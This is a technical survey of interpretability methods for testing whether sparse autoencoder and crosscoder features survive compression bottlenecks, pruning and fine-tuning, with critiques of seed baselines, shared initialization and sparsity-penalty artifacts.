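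Much of the improvement seems to come from using a shared space rather than from transport itself. A simpler version, which replaced each latent's set of vectors with their weighted average, scored 55.2% on the neighbouring Gemma layers, compared with 58.6% for the full method. Between layers 12 and 25, the simpler version scored higher, with 39.6% compared with 33.6%. The average may be good enough for a first comparison across a bottleneck.

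### Matches that come from the residual stream

If a layer adds only a small update to the residual stream, the vectors before and after the layer are nearly the same. Two SAEs trained on these vectors have almost the same training data, so their latents can match even if the layer did nothing with the features. Balcells and colleagues think this probably explains the latents that pass through several layers of GPT-2.

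Other results fit this explanation. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that residual-stream vectors at neighbouring layers are similar, and more so in larger models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared latents in layers 5 and 6 of a language model. Pairs with very similar directions also had similar descriptions (an average score of 0.682, against 0.157 for pairs with dissimilar directions). But most of the close pairs responded to a single token, typically a name such as "Cruz" or "Scott". The residual stream contains the current token's identity from the start and can carry it forward unchanged.

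Cao and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion. Their GPT-2 SAEs take the residual stream as input, which is a running total of layer updates, and matching by decoder cosine worked well between neighbouring layers. Their Gemma SAEs take the outputs of feed-forward layers, which are separate updates, and the same method found a similar partner for only 20.4% of latents. The models and SAE types also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input.

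Balagansky and colleagues tested feature matching by skipping a layer of Gemma 2 and predicting its output. They either passed the matched latents through the next SAE's decoder or reused the previous layer's SAE reconstruction without matching. The two methods did about equally well in later layers, but matching did worse in earlier ones. Good predictions from matched latents therefore don't show that the matching found anything beyond the similarity of the vectors at adjacent layers.

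The multi-layer study trained one SAE on all layers at once, so it didn't need to match latents between layers. It found that on any single token, a latent tended to be active at only one layer. If the residual stream simply carried every feature forward, the same latents should have stayed active across layers.

If a bottleneck has no path around it, any information about the input found after it must have come through it. In multi-head latent attention, however, the residual stream runs alongside the compressed vector, so an SAE trained on the stream after the attention layer could find most of the original features even if the compressed vector contained none of them. The SAE used after compression should therefore be trained on the compressed vector itself. Researchers who have to use the residual stream can replace the compressed vector with its average over many tokens, run the model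 again and count the matches that remain, since those don't depend on the bottleneck.

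## Two separately trained SAEs: findings and the problem of random seeds

A search of preprints turned up no study that trains one SAE on the activations entering a learned bottleneck, trains another on those leaving it, and matches their latents. The search did not cover image connectors, latent attention and audio codecs separately, so such a study may still exist. The nearest cases each lack something. Bal trained SAEs only on the far side of a toy bottleneck. Yeung retrained SAEs on compressed GPT-2 activations, but no training shaped the compression. In their 2025 work on pruned models, Gupte and colleagues compared how well old and new SAEs reconstructed the activations, without matching latents. (They also found that pruning the old SAE worked about as well as training a new one.)

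The fullest evidence on matching two dictionaries after compression comes from pruned language models, which have no bottleneck.

### A separate SAE for each pruned model

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the original and pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They removed between 20% and 60% of the weights, either with Wanda or by magnitude, and did not retrain the models afterwards. Each SAE took its input from the residual stream, at layer 12 of the Gemma models or layer 8 of Llama. It had 64 active latents per token and eight latents per dimension, or 9,216 latents in total for Gemma 3. They used 1.5 million tokens of training text, with three to five seeds per condition.

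A latent from the original model counted as surviving if it and a latent from the pruned model were mutual nearest neighbours and their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model | Weights removed | Wanda: survived | Wanda: perplexity | Magnitude: survived | Magnitude: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 83.9% | 286 | 73.2% | 94 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 66.9% | 822 | 52.1% | 333 |
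| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | 17.3% | 110,751 | 1.2% | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 79.4% | 489 | 21.3% | 2,359 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 71.1% | 53 | 51.1% | 2,583 |

Before pruning, the perplexities were 64 for Gemma 3, 410 for Gemma 2 and 18 for Llama. Borobia and colleagues call the Gemma 2 figure anomalous and suspect that the short context of 256 tokens caused it.

Wanda preserved more latents in every row. Borobia and colleagues write that it also gave better perplexity throughout, but their figures for Gemma 3 show worse perplexity with Wanda when 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights were removed. In the Llama row, magnitude pruning raised perplexity from 18 to 2,583, leaving the model barely able to predict text, yet half of its latents count as surviving. Features at layer 8 could survive even if later layers fail, but the result raises the question of what the matches measure.

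The study also includes a frozen-SAE test on Gemma 3, in which a public SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained before pruning and 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights. Borobia and colleagues recommend reusing such SAEs on models pruned with Wanda. But at that level of pruning the model's perplexity was 34,020, so the low error does not show that the model still works.

### Rare latents and the ablation test

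Borobia and colleagues sorted the original model's latents into fifths by how often each one fires. The rarest fifth survived far better than the most frequent fifth, a result they call their most striking.

| Condition | Rarest fifth survived | Most frequent fifth survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 30% removed | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 50% removed | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda, 30% removed | 86.7% | 55.0% |
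| Llama, Wanda, 50% removed | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama, magnitude, 50% removed | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of latents to the most frequent. A logistic regression using only the firing rate and the share of weights removed predicted survival with an AUC of 0.80. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to affect frequent latents because they represent generic information spread over many shared weights, while rare latents rely on a few specialised weights.

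They also tested whether surviving latents have a larger effect on the model's predictions. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the best matches and the 100 with the worst. They set one latent at a time to zero and put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model. They then measured how much the model's prediction changed at the last token of 64 prompts, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two predictions are identical. In the original Gemma 3, the average was 0.695 for the best-matched latents and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The largest gap in any model was 1.2%. They conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

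The test was very unlikely to find a difference. As described, it compares the ablated output with the untouched model's output, so every score includes the error from replacing the activation with its reconstruction. In Gemma 3, that reconstruction fails to capture 37% of the variance. Only 64 of 9,216 latents are active at a time, so an average latent fires on 0.7% of tokens, and zeroing it adds little to the large effect that all latents share. Subtracting the score for the reconstruction with nothing ablated would isolate each latent's own contribution. Until someone does that, it remains an open question whether survival predicts importance in these models.

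### Why the survival rates are too high

Borobia and colleagues also matched SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. On average, 2.8% of latents matched (range 1.1% to 3.9%), compared with 50% to 80% between original and lightly pruned models. They take this 18- to 29-fold gap as confirmation that their survival rates reflect pruning and not the randomness of SAE training.

The gap between the two match rates suggests a problem. Two SAEs for the same model are trained on the same activations, and pruning can only make their training data less alike. If changing the seed alone leaves about 3% of latents matching, changing the seed and pruning the model should leave no more than that. A 67% match rate is possible only if something besides the activations makes the two SAEs similar.

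Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between conditions. This implies that the SAEs for the original and pruned models both started from that seed, though they do not state this outright. Pruning does not change the layer's width, so the same seed would normally give both SAEs identical random decoder directions before training.

A shared start could produce matches in two ways. A latent that starts near a real feature in both models might learn that feature in both. Such a match is genuine, and sharing a seed is then a sensible way to reduce noise. But training might also barely move the latent, so its two copies match only because both are still close to the same random vector. They would then match even if pruning had destroyed every feature in the model.

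If some latents never moved from their starting directions, that would also explain why rare latents survive best. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction loss changes a latent's decoder direction only through tokens on which the latent fires, so the rarest latents get the least training. Latents can also move somewhat and still pass the 0.7 threshold. If two directions each have a cosine of c with their shared starting direction and have drifted from it in unrelated ways, the cosine between them is about c², which is above 0.7 when c is above 0.84.

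*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that decoder directions can stay this close to their start. After 5% of the training steps, most decoder directions in a JumpReLU SAE had barely turned, although the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. That 5% was about 6,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, so the rates add up to about 1.2. Borobia and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at a rate that began at 0.00005 and declined along a cosine curve. If it fell to zero, the rates add up to 0.5 over the whole run. The comparison is rough because the SAEs differ in other ways, but it makes it plausible that latents in Borobia and colleagues' SAEs barely moved.

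Input normalization is another uncertainty. Borobia and colleagues rescaled the activations using the mean and spread of 50,000 samples, but do not report whether they computed these separately for each pruned model. If they did, the same feature could have different directions in the two sets of rescaled coordinates, which would lower the number of genuine matches. It would not affect latents that were still near a shared random start, so normalization can't explain the high survival rates.

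The claim that the matches come largely from a shared initialization is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. The simplest control is to match the seed 0 SAE from the original model with the seed 1 SAE from the pruned model, which needs no new training because every condition already has several seeds. If survival drops from 67% to about 3%, the shared initialization accounts for nearly all the matches. Comparing each trained decoder direction with its initial value would then show which latents had moved. A stricter control would train an SAE from seed 0 on unrelated vectors of the same width. Any latent that still matched would do so because of its initialization.

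Other studies give mixed support to the finding that rarer latents survive better. Duan's study of quantization found the same pattern after allowing for activation strength. It used a single frozen SAE, which cannot produce matches from a shared start, so some of the effect may be real. But when SAEs are trained from independent seeds, rare latents are the hardest to match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that latents that almost never reappeared with a new seed fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that nearly always did. A shared start would explain why Borobia and colleagues found the reverse.

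### How well SAEs normally agree

Seeds often disagree, but agreement of 1% to 4% is unusually low. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that 30% of latents recurred across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov and colleagues studied the same layer as Borobia and colleagues, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of similar size. They found that 56% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs at a cosine similarity of 0.7. They did not require mutual nearest neighbours, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same result in their main experiment.

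Short training probably explains the difference. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict one-to-one match was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the full-data SAE at 5 million tokens, so measuring it would not have revealed that the dictionary was still changing.

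Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports the same order of events in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Liu took each latent's highest cosine with any latent from another seed and averaged over latents. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when this average was still no higher than for random dictionaries. The average then rose for more than 1,000 epochs to 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random value.

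The average best match between random directions depends strongly on the number of dimensions. It is about 0.11 for 9,216 random directions in 1,152 dimensions, as in the Gemma 3 SAEs, and nearly 0.5 for 16,384 random directions in 64 dimensions. An average best match of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence that two SAEs agree before a narrow bottleneck, but almost no evidence that they agree after it. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every stability score against such a random baseline. In its short training runs on stored activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random value.

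Liu also found that restarting dead latents during training, as many recipes do, can misleadingly raise agreement between seeds. In Liu's experiment, agreement rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level reached without restarts. Borobia and colleagues restarted dead latents every 2,000 steps, so some of the matches between their SAEs may also be a result of restarts.

### What happens to latents that do not recur

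More training reduces disagreement between seeds but does not remove it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. All of them saw the same activations in the same order, so only the random start differed. For each latent in one SAE, they estimated the probability that it would reappear:

p = (number of other SAEs with a latent at cosine ≥ 0.7) / 95

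A latent counted as stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if p was at most 0.05. About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable. With ten billion training tokens, 8% were still unstable.

The unstable latents had little effect on the model. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their lower firing rate, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. Their automatic descriptions contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

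An unstable latent need not be noise. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder directions of the unstable latents from one seed and found the r directions that best summarise them. Let P be the projection onto those r directions, and let X be the matrix of unstable decoder directions from another seed. The share of X that lies in the first seed's subspace is

‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

This share was nearly as high as when the summary came from X's own seed. The individual latents differ between seeds but cover much the same region of the activation space.

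Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a toy experiment, using 32-dimensional activations built from 100 features. Eighty of the features could point anywhere, while the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can divide a crowded plane in many ways that reconstruct the data about equally well.

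An SAE trained on the compressed activations could divide such a region differently from one trained on the originals, making the region's features look lost. Comparing subspaces would detect this. If the bottleneck is a linear map W, the directions found before compression must first be mapped through W. The test can show that the region survived, but not that every feature in it did.

The baseline also varies with the SAE and the layer. At layer 7 of GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, though these SAEs explained less variance than TopK SAEs with similar sparsity. In another set of TopK runs, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. Researchers therefore can't reuse a baseline from one paper in another. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic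 Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction.

### Recovery on synthetic data

Two SAEs can agree and still both be wrong, or both miss the same features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. They matched each SAE to these numbers, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, which nobody could do for a real model.

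When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

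This limits what any comparison of dictionaries can detect. If neither SAE finds the rare features, a bottleneck could delete all of them without changing the survival rate. The same problem adds to the doubts about the rare latents in pruned models, since a latent that seldom fires may not correspond to a rare feature.

TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models. On real activations, TopK SAEs scored about as close to partly random SAEs as the other designs did.

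### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built those partly random SAEs as baselines. One version had random decoder directions that training could not change, and another had a random encoder. In a third, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept, where 0.5 is chance, and editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

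| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions fitted the latents nearly as well when the decoder stayed near its random start (0.88) as after full training (0.90).

On every measure except variance explained, the best baseline roughly matches the fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude more generally that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, which is too strong. In their significance tests, the fully trained SAE did better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The results still show that a latent can have a convincing description and a useful effect while its direction is close to random.

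This matters most when two SAEs share a seed. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a tighter limit, keeping each latent's cosine with its starting direction at 0.9 or above, so that no latent could turn more than 26 degrees. The SAE still explained 73% of the variance and scored 0.71 on editing. If two such SAEs were trained from the same seed on different activations, their matched latents would have a typical cosine of about 0.9², or 0.81. At a threshold of 0.7, nearly every latent would appear to survive, and the SAEs' scores on the usual quality checks would give little cause for concern.

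### Massive activations

The most important latents can be the least reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, traces this to the same enormous values that can make an SAE's reconstruction score misleading. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

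A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component in many ways. Let v be its direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. One latent along v reconstructs v exactly, but so do two tilted latents whose sideways parts cancel:

v = (1/√2) · (v + u)/√2 + (1/√2) · (v − u)/√2

TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it does not favour the single latent over the tilted pair as long as both fit within k. Another seed may use a different sideways direction u′. If u and u′ are perpendicular, the latents (v + u)/√2 and (v + u′)/√2 have a cosine of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 counts them as different. An L1 penalty favours the single latent, because its activation is 1 while the pair's activations add up to 1.41.

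Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Delisle and Tan then added a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE, which raised the share of the top 50 that had a match from 6% to 95% with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

The tilted latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so they barely affect a survival rate that counts every latent equally. But they could dominate a survival rate that weights latents by importance or counts only the top 50. A bottleneck that passed every feature perfectly could then seem to destroy most of what the model relies on. Gemma-2-2B did not have this problem, because 87% of its top 50 latents recurred.

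To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the first principal component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%. For an existing SAE, it works nearly as well to exclude from the ranking any latents that overlap with the component. Across the whole dictionary, agreement stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations are not the main cause of disagreement between seeds.

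Those dictionary-wide rates also help explain the low agreement in Borobia and colleagues' pruning study. Delisle and Tan trained on only 5 million tokens for 20,000 steps, similar to the pruning study, but used a learning rate six times as high. The pruning study's low learning rate is therefore a likely reason why so few of its latents matched across seeds.

### Latents that recur across dictionary sizes

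Some latents recur in SAEs of different sizes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. When the training texts came from different sources, 26% to 59% of latents still matched.

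Peng and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and the data and the SAE's sparsity meet further conditions, a small dictionary recovers the most common features, and a larger one recovers those plus some less common ones. General features may disappear when they split, but should return in a large enough SAE. They found cases of this in SAEs trained on hierarchies of prefixes, places and species.

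If the theorem describes real SAEs, dictionary size can affect a before-and-after comparison in two ways. If a bottleneck removes some common features, the after-SAE would have latents free for rarer features that the before-SAE had no room for, and these would wrongly look new. If the number of latents is a fixed multiple of the width, the after-SAE of a narrow bottleneck is smaller and would miss some of the rarer features that passed through. With 18,432 latents before and 4,096 after, one-to-one matching can show at most about 22% survival. Using the same number of latents on both sides avoids that ceiling.

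### Correcting a survival rate

With a suitable baseline, a researcher can correct a raw survival rate for disagreement between seeds. This takes three match rates, all measured with the same rule, threshold and dictionary size, and with independent seeds:

- S, between a before-SAE and an after-SAE
- B, between two before-SAEs
- R, between a before-SAE and a random dictionary

Let q be the true share of latents whose features survive. If those latents match at rate B and the others match only by chance, then

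S = qB + (1 − q)R

q = (S − R) / (B − R)

With made-up values of S = 45%, B = 60% and R = 1%, the corrected survival rate is 44/59, or about 75%. Without the correction, more than half of the features would seem to be lost.

The formula assumes that an SAE finds a surviving feature as easily after the bottleneck as before it. Matching two SAEs trained on activations after the bottleneck checks this assumption. If only 50% of their latents match, using that figure in place of B raises the estimate to 44/49, or 90%. Reporting both estimates shows how much the result depends on the assumption.

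It also assumes that the bottleneck is equally likely to remove features that SAEs find reliably and features that they don't. Suppose that half the latents always recur with a new seed and the other half recur 20% of the time, so that B is 60%. Ignoring chance matches, two bottlenecks could give these results:

| What the bottleneck removes | True survival | S | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature behind the unreliable latents | 50% | 50% | 83% |
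| Half the features behind the reliable latents | 75% | 35% | 58% |

The correction ranks the two bottlenecks in the wrong order. A safer approach is to train several SAEs on each side of the bottleneck, keep only the latents that recur in nearly every SAE trained before it, and report survival for those. B is then close to 1, so the correction has little effect, but the result covers only the stable latents.

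The formula gives an impossible answer for the pruning study. For Gemma 3 with 30% of its weights removed by Wanda, S is 66.9%. SAEs trained on the original model with two different seeds match on 2.7% of latents, and chance matches at a cosine of 0.7 are negligible, so the corrected survival rate is about 2,500%. The two rates can't have come from comparable conditions. Matching latents across independent seeds would fix this, but with a baseline of 2.7%, the estimate would be based on only about 250 of the 9,216 latents.

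## One dictionary trained on both sides

A crosscoder learns one sparse dictionary from the activations on both sides of the bottleneck, so there is no need to match latents between two dictionaries. Latent 17 before the bottleneck is also latent 17 after it, though training with a new seed can still produce a different dictionary.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design. Let x be the before-activation and y the after-activation on the same token. Each side has its own encoder and decoder, and the two sides share one sparse code z:

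z = ReLU(W_enc x + W′_enc y + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b,  ŷ = W′_dec z + b′

Latent i therefore has one activation, zᵢ, and two decoder directions, dᵢ before the bottleneck and d′ᵢ after it. The training loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)

The two sides can have different widths. Suppose x has 4,096 numbers, y has 512, and the dictionary has 32,768 latents. W_enc is then a 32,768 × 4,096 matrix and W′_enc a 32,768 × 512 matrix, so W_enc x and W′_enc y both have 32,768 entries and can be added. The directions dᵢ and d′ᵢ have different numbers of entries, but the loss uses only their norms.

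Training needs more care when the two sides have different numbers of vectors. If a bottleneck turns four tokens into one vector, a researcher could treat the four activations before the bottleneck as separate spaces, since a crosscoder can have any number of spaces.

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions, which pushes weak directions all the way to zero and so produces latents that belong to one side only. A more obvious penalty, the length of the two directions joined into one vector, √(‖dᵢ‖² + ‖d′ᵢ‖²), would push weak directions towards zero much less strongly. For a latent with lengths 1 and 0.1, cutting the shorter direction to zero lowers the summed penalty by 0.1 but the joint one by only 0.005.

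### Relative decoder norm

The lengths of a latent's two decoder directions show which side it helps to reconstruct. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this measure, written here for a bottleneck:

Δᵢ = ½ (1 + (‖d′ᵢ‖ − ‖dᵢ‖) / max(‖dᵢ‖, ‖d′ᵢ‖))

With their cut-offs, a latent is before-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and after-only if Δ is at least 0.9. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a simpler ratio, the length on one side divided by the sum of both lengths. The table compares the two measures for four made-up latents.

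| Latent | Length before | Length after | Δ | After ÷ sum | Class by Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.47 | shared |
| B | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.13 | before-only |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.91 | after-only |
| D | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | none |

With a cut-off of 0.1, latent B is before-only under Δ but unclassified under the simpler ratio, so a cut-off chosen for one measure can't be reused for the other. Latent D is half as strong after the bottleneck as before it, and belongs to no class. A study that reports only the three classes would leave out latent D, even though compression is likely to weaken features.

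### The original experiments

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a preliminary lab note in which one experiment comes close to a before-and-after comparison. They trained a crosscoder on the vectors entering a feed-forward layer and the vectors the layer adds to the residual stream. The encoder read only the input, while the decoders reconstructed both sets of vectors.

The latents fell into three clear groups: input-only, shared and output-only. The output-only latents often represented more abstract concepts. One responded to words that indicate uniqueness, and the input latents that drove it each responded to a particular word, such as "special" or "exceptional". Shared latents tended to have only weakly similar directions on the two sides, and the similarity varied widely, so matching latents by direction would have missed many shared ones.

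The residual stream carries features past a feed-forward layer, so the layer is not a bottleneck and an input-only latent there is not a lost feature. But an encoder that reads only the input would suit a bottleneck with no path around it, because y then depends on x alone. The drawback is that z would not show whether a feature can be read from y.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of 1 million latents, 4,000 to 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and most of these had no obvious interpretation. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version became the main use of crosscoders. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) is more relevant to feature loss because it tracks a latent's decoder direction as a network learns one task after another.

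### Latents that only look exclusive

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found that most latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model were present in both models. They traced this error to the L1 penalty, which can cause it in two ways.

**Complete shrinkage** happens when a feature is weaker on one side. Suppose a latent should contribute a vector of length m to y, and let n be the length it actually contributes. The crosscoder minimises (m − n)² + λn, so the best n is m − λ/2, or zero if m is below λ/2. With λ = 1, contributions of 2 before the bottleneck and 0.4 after it become 1.5 and 0. The latent is then before-only, even though the feature kept a fifth of its strength. The remaining part of the feature becomes reconstruction error in y.

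**Latent decoupling** happens when a before-only latent and an after-only latent represent a feature that one shared latent could represent. The shared latent has a penalty of z(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖). If the two separate latents always fire together, their penalties are z‖d‖ and z‖d′‖, which add up to the same amount. The loss is therefore the same for both solutions, but the separate latents look like one feature lost and another gained. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a base-only and a chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in when the models use a feature.

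For a linear bottleneck, the after-only latents give a rough check on such errors. If y = Wx, every feature in y was already in x, so a large number of after-only latents suggests decoupling. A latent can also be after-only without decoupling if its feature is too faint in x to get a decoder direction there but makes up a larger part of y.

#### Latent scaling

To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues take a chat-only latent with chat direction d and ask what multiple of it best fits the other model's activations. If aₜ is the activation vector on token t, the least-squares answer is

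β = Σₜ zₜ(d · aₜ) / (‖d‖² Σₜ zₜ²)

They compute β for both models and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Two variants of the ratio distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. The cause is shrinkage if the latent helps explain what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base model. It is decoupling if the latent helps explain the base model's reconstruction, which means other latents already cover the feature.

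To apply this test to a bottleneck, a researcher needs a direction after the bottleneck that corresponds to dᵢ, the direction before it. If the bottleneck is linear, this can be Wdᵢ. Otherwise, the researcher can fit a direction to the reconstruction error of y on the tokens where latent i fires, then check on separate tokens that the direction still reduces the error.

#### What BatchTopK changed

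Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the nk largest values of zᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖) and sets the other activations to zero. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes a short direction to zero. A decoupled pair also uses two of the nk activations, while a shared latent would use one.

The table shows how many latents seemed exclusive to the fine-tuned model and what share of these were false, with a ratio above 0.6.

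| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The paper gives a false rate of 0.0% for BatchTopK in the last two rows, but those crosscoders had no exclusive latents that could have been false.

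BatchTopK also left few latents above the cut-off of 0.9. In Gemma, the number of latents exclusive to the base model fell from 1,437 to 5. The cut-off seems too strict for this design. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, Minder and colleagues found 979 with both diagnostic ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. Many latents specific to the chat model therefore had a Δ below 0.9.

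### How joint training can hide a loss

False exclusives make a bottleneck look more destructive than it is. The opposite error is also possible, and BatchTopK can make it more likely.

Suppose that the before-activation is d₁ on every token about dogs and d₂ on every token about cats, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. The bottleneck turns both into the same vector g, also of length 1. Nothing after the bottleneck distinguishes dogs from cats. At least three dictionaries reconstruct both sides perfectly:

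| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Penalty ÷ λ | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog latent (d₁ before, g after) and cat latent (d₂ before, g after) | 1 | 2 | Both features survive |
| Before-only dog and cat latents, after-only animal latent | 2 | 2 | Two features lost, one gained |
| Shared animal latent, before-only latents for what is specific to dogs and to cats | 2 | 2.41 | The general feature survives, the distinction is lost |

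The third dictionary describes the bottleneck best, but it has the highest L1 penalty. BatchTopK favours the first, which needs only one active latent per token but shows no features as lost. A researcher can check for this error by comparing the shared latents with each other. The dog and cat latents have perpendicular directions before the bottleneck and identical ones after it.

Competition for places in the dictionary also favours shared latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A latent that reduces the error on one side by r and adds p to the penalty has a net benefit of r − p, while a shared latent that does the same on both sides has a net benefit of 2(r − p). BatchTopK has a similar bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 on each side, or 1.2 in total, beats an exclusive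 one that reduces it by 1.0 on one side.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size on artificial activations with known features. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones fired more often. In real models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. They suggest that when dictionary space is limited, an exclusive latent has to cover several features to be learned. If so, one before-only latent may represent several lost features, while other lost features have no latent. Counting before-only latents would then underestimate the number of lost features.

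Their remedy is to set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and give them only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty. These latents capture much of what the two models have in common, and the exclusive latents become easier to interpret. Each shared latent has the same decoder direction on both sides, which is impossible when the models' widths differ. Requiring only that each shared latent's two decoder vectors have equal length would still work.

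Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve some latents for each side and fix those latents' decoder directions for the other side at zero. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 features, 102 of them exclusive to one side. Every design learned the exclusive features later than the shared ones. The design with reserved latents recovered more of the exclusive features, but it also produced more false exclusives.

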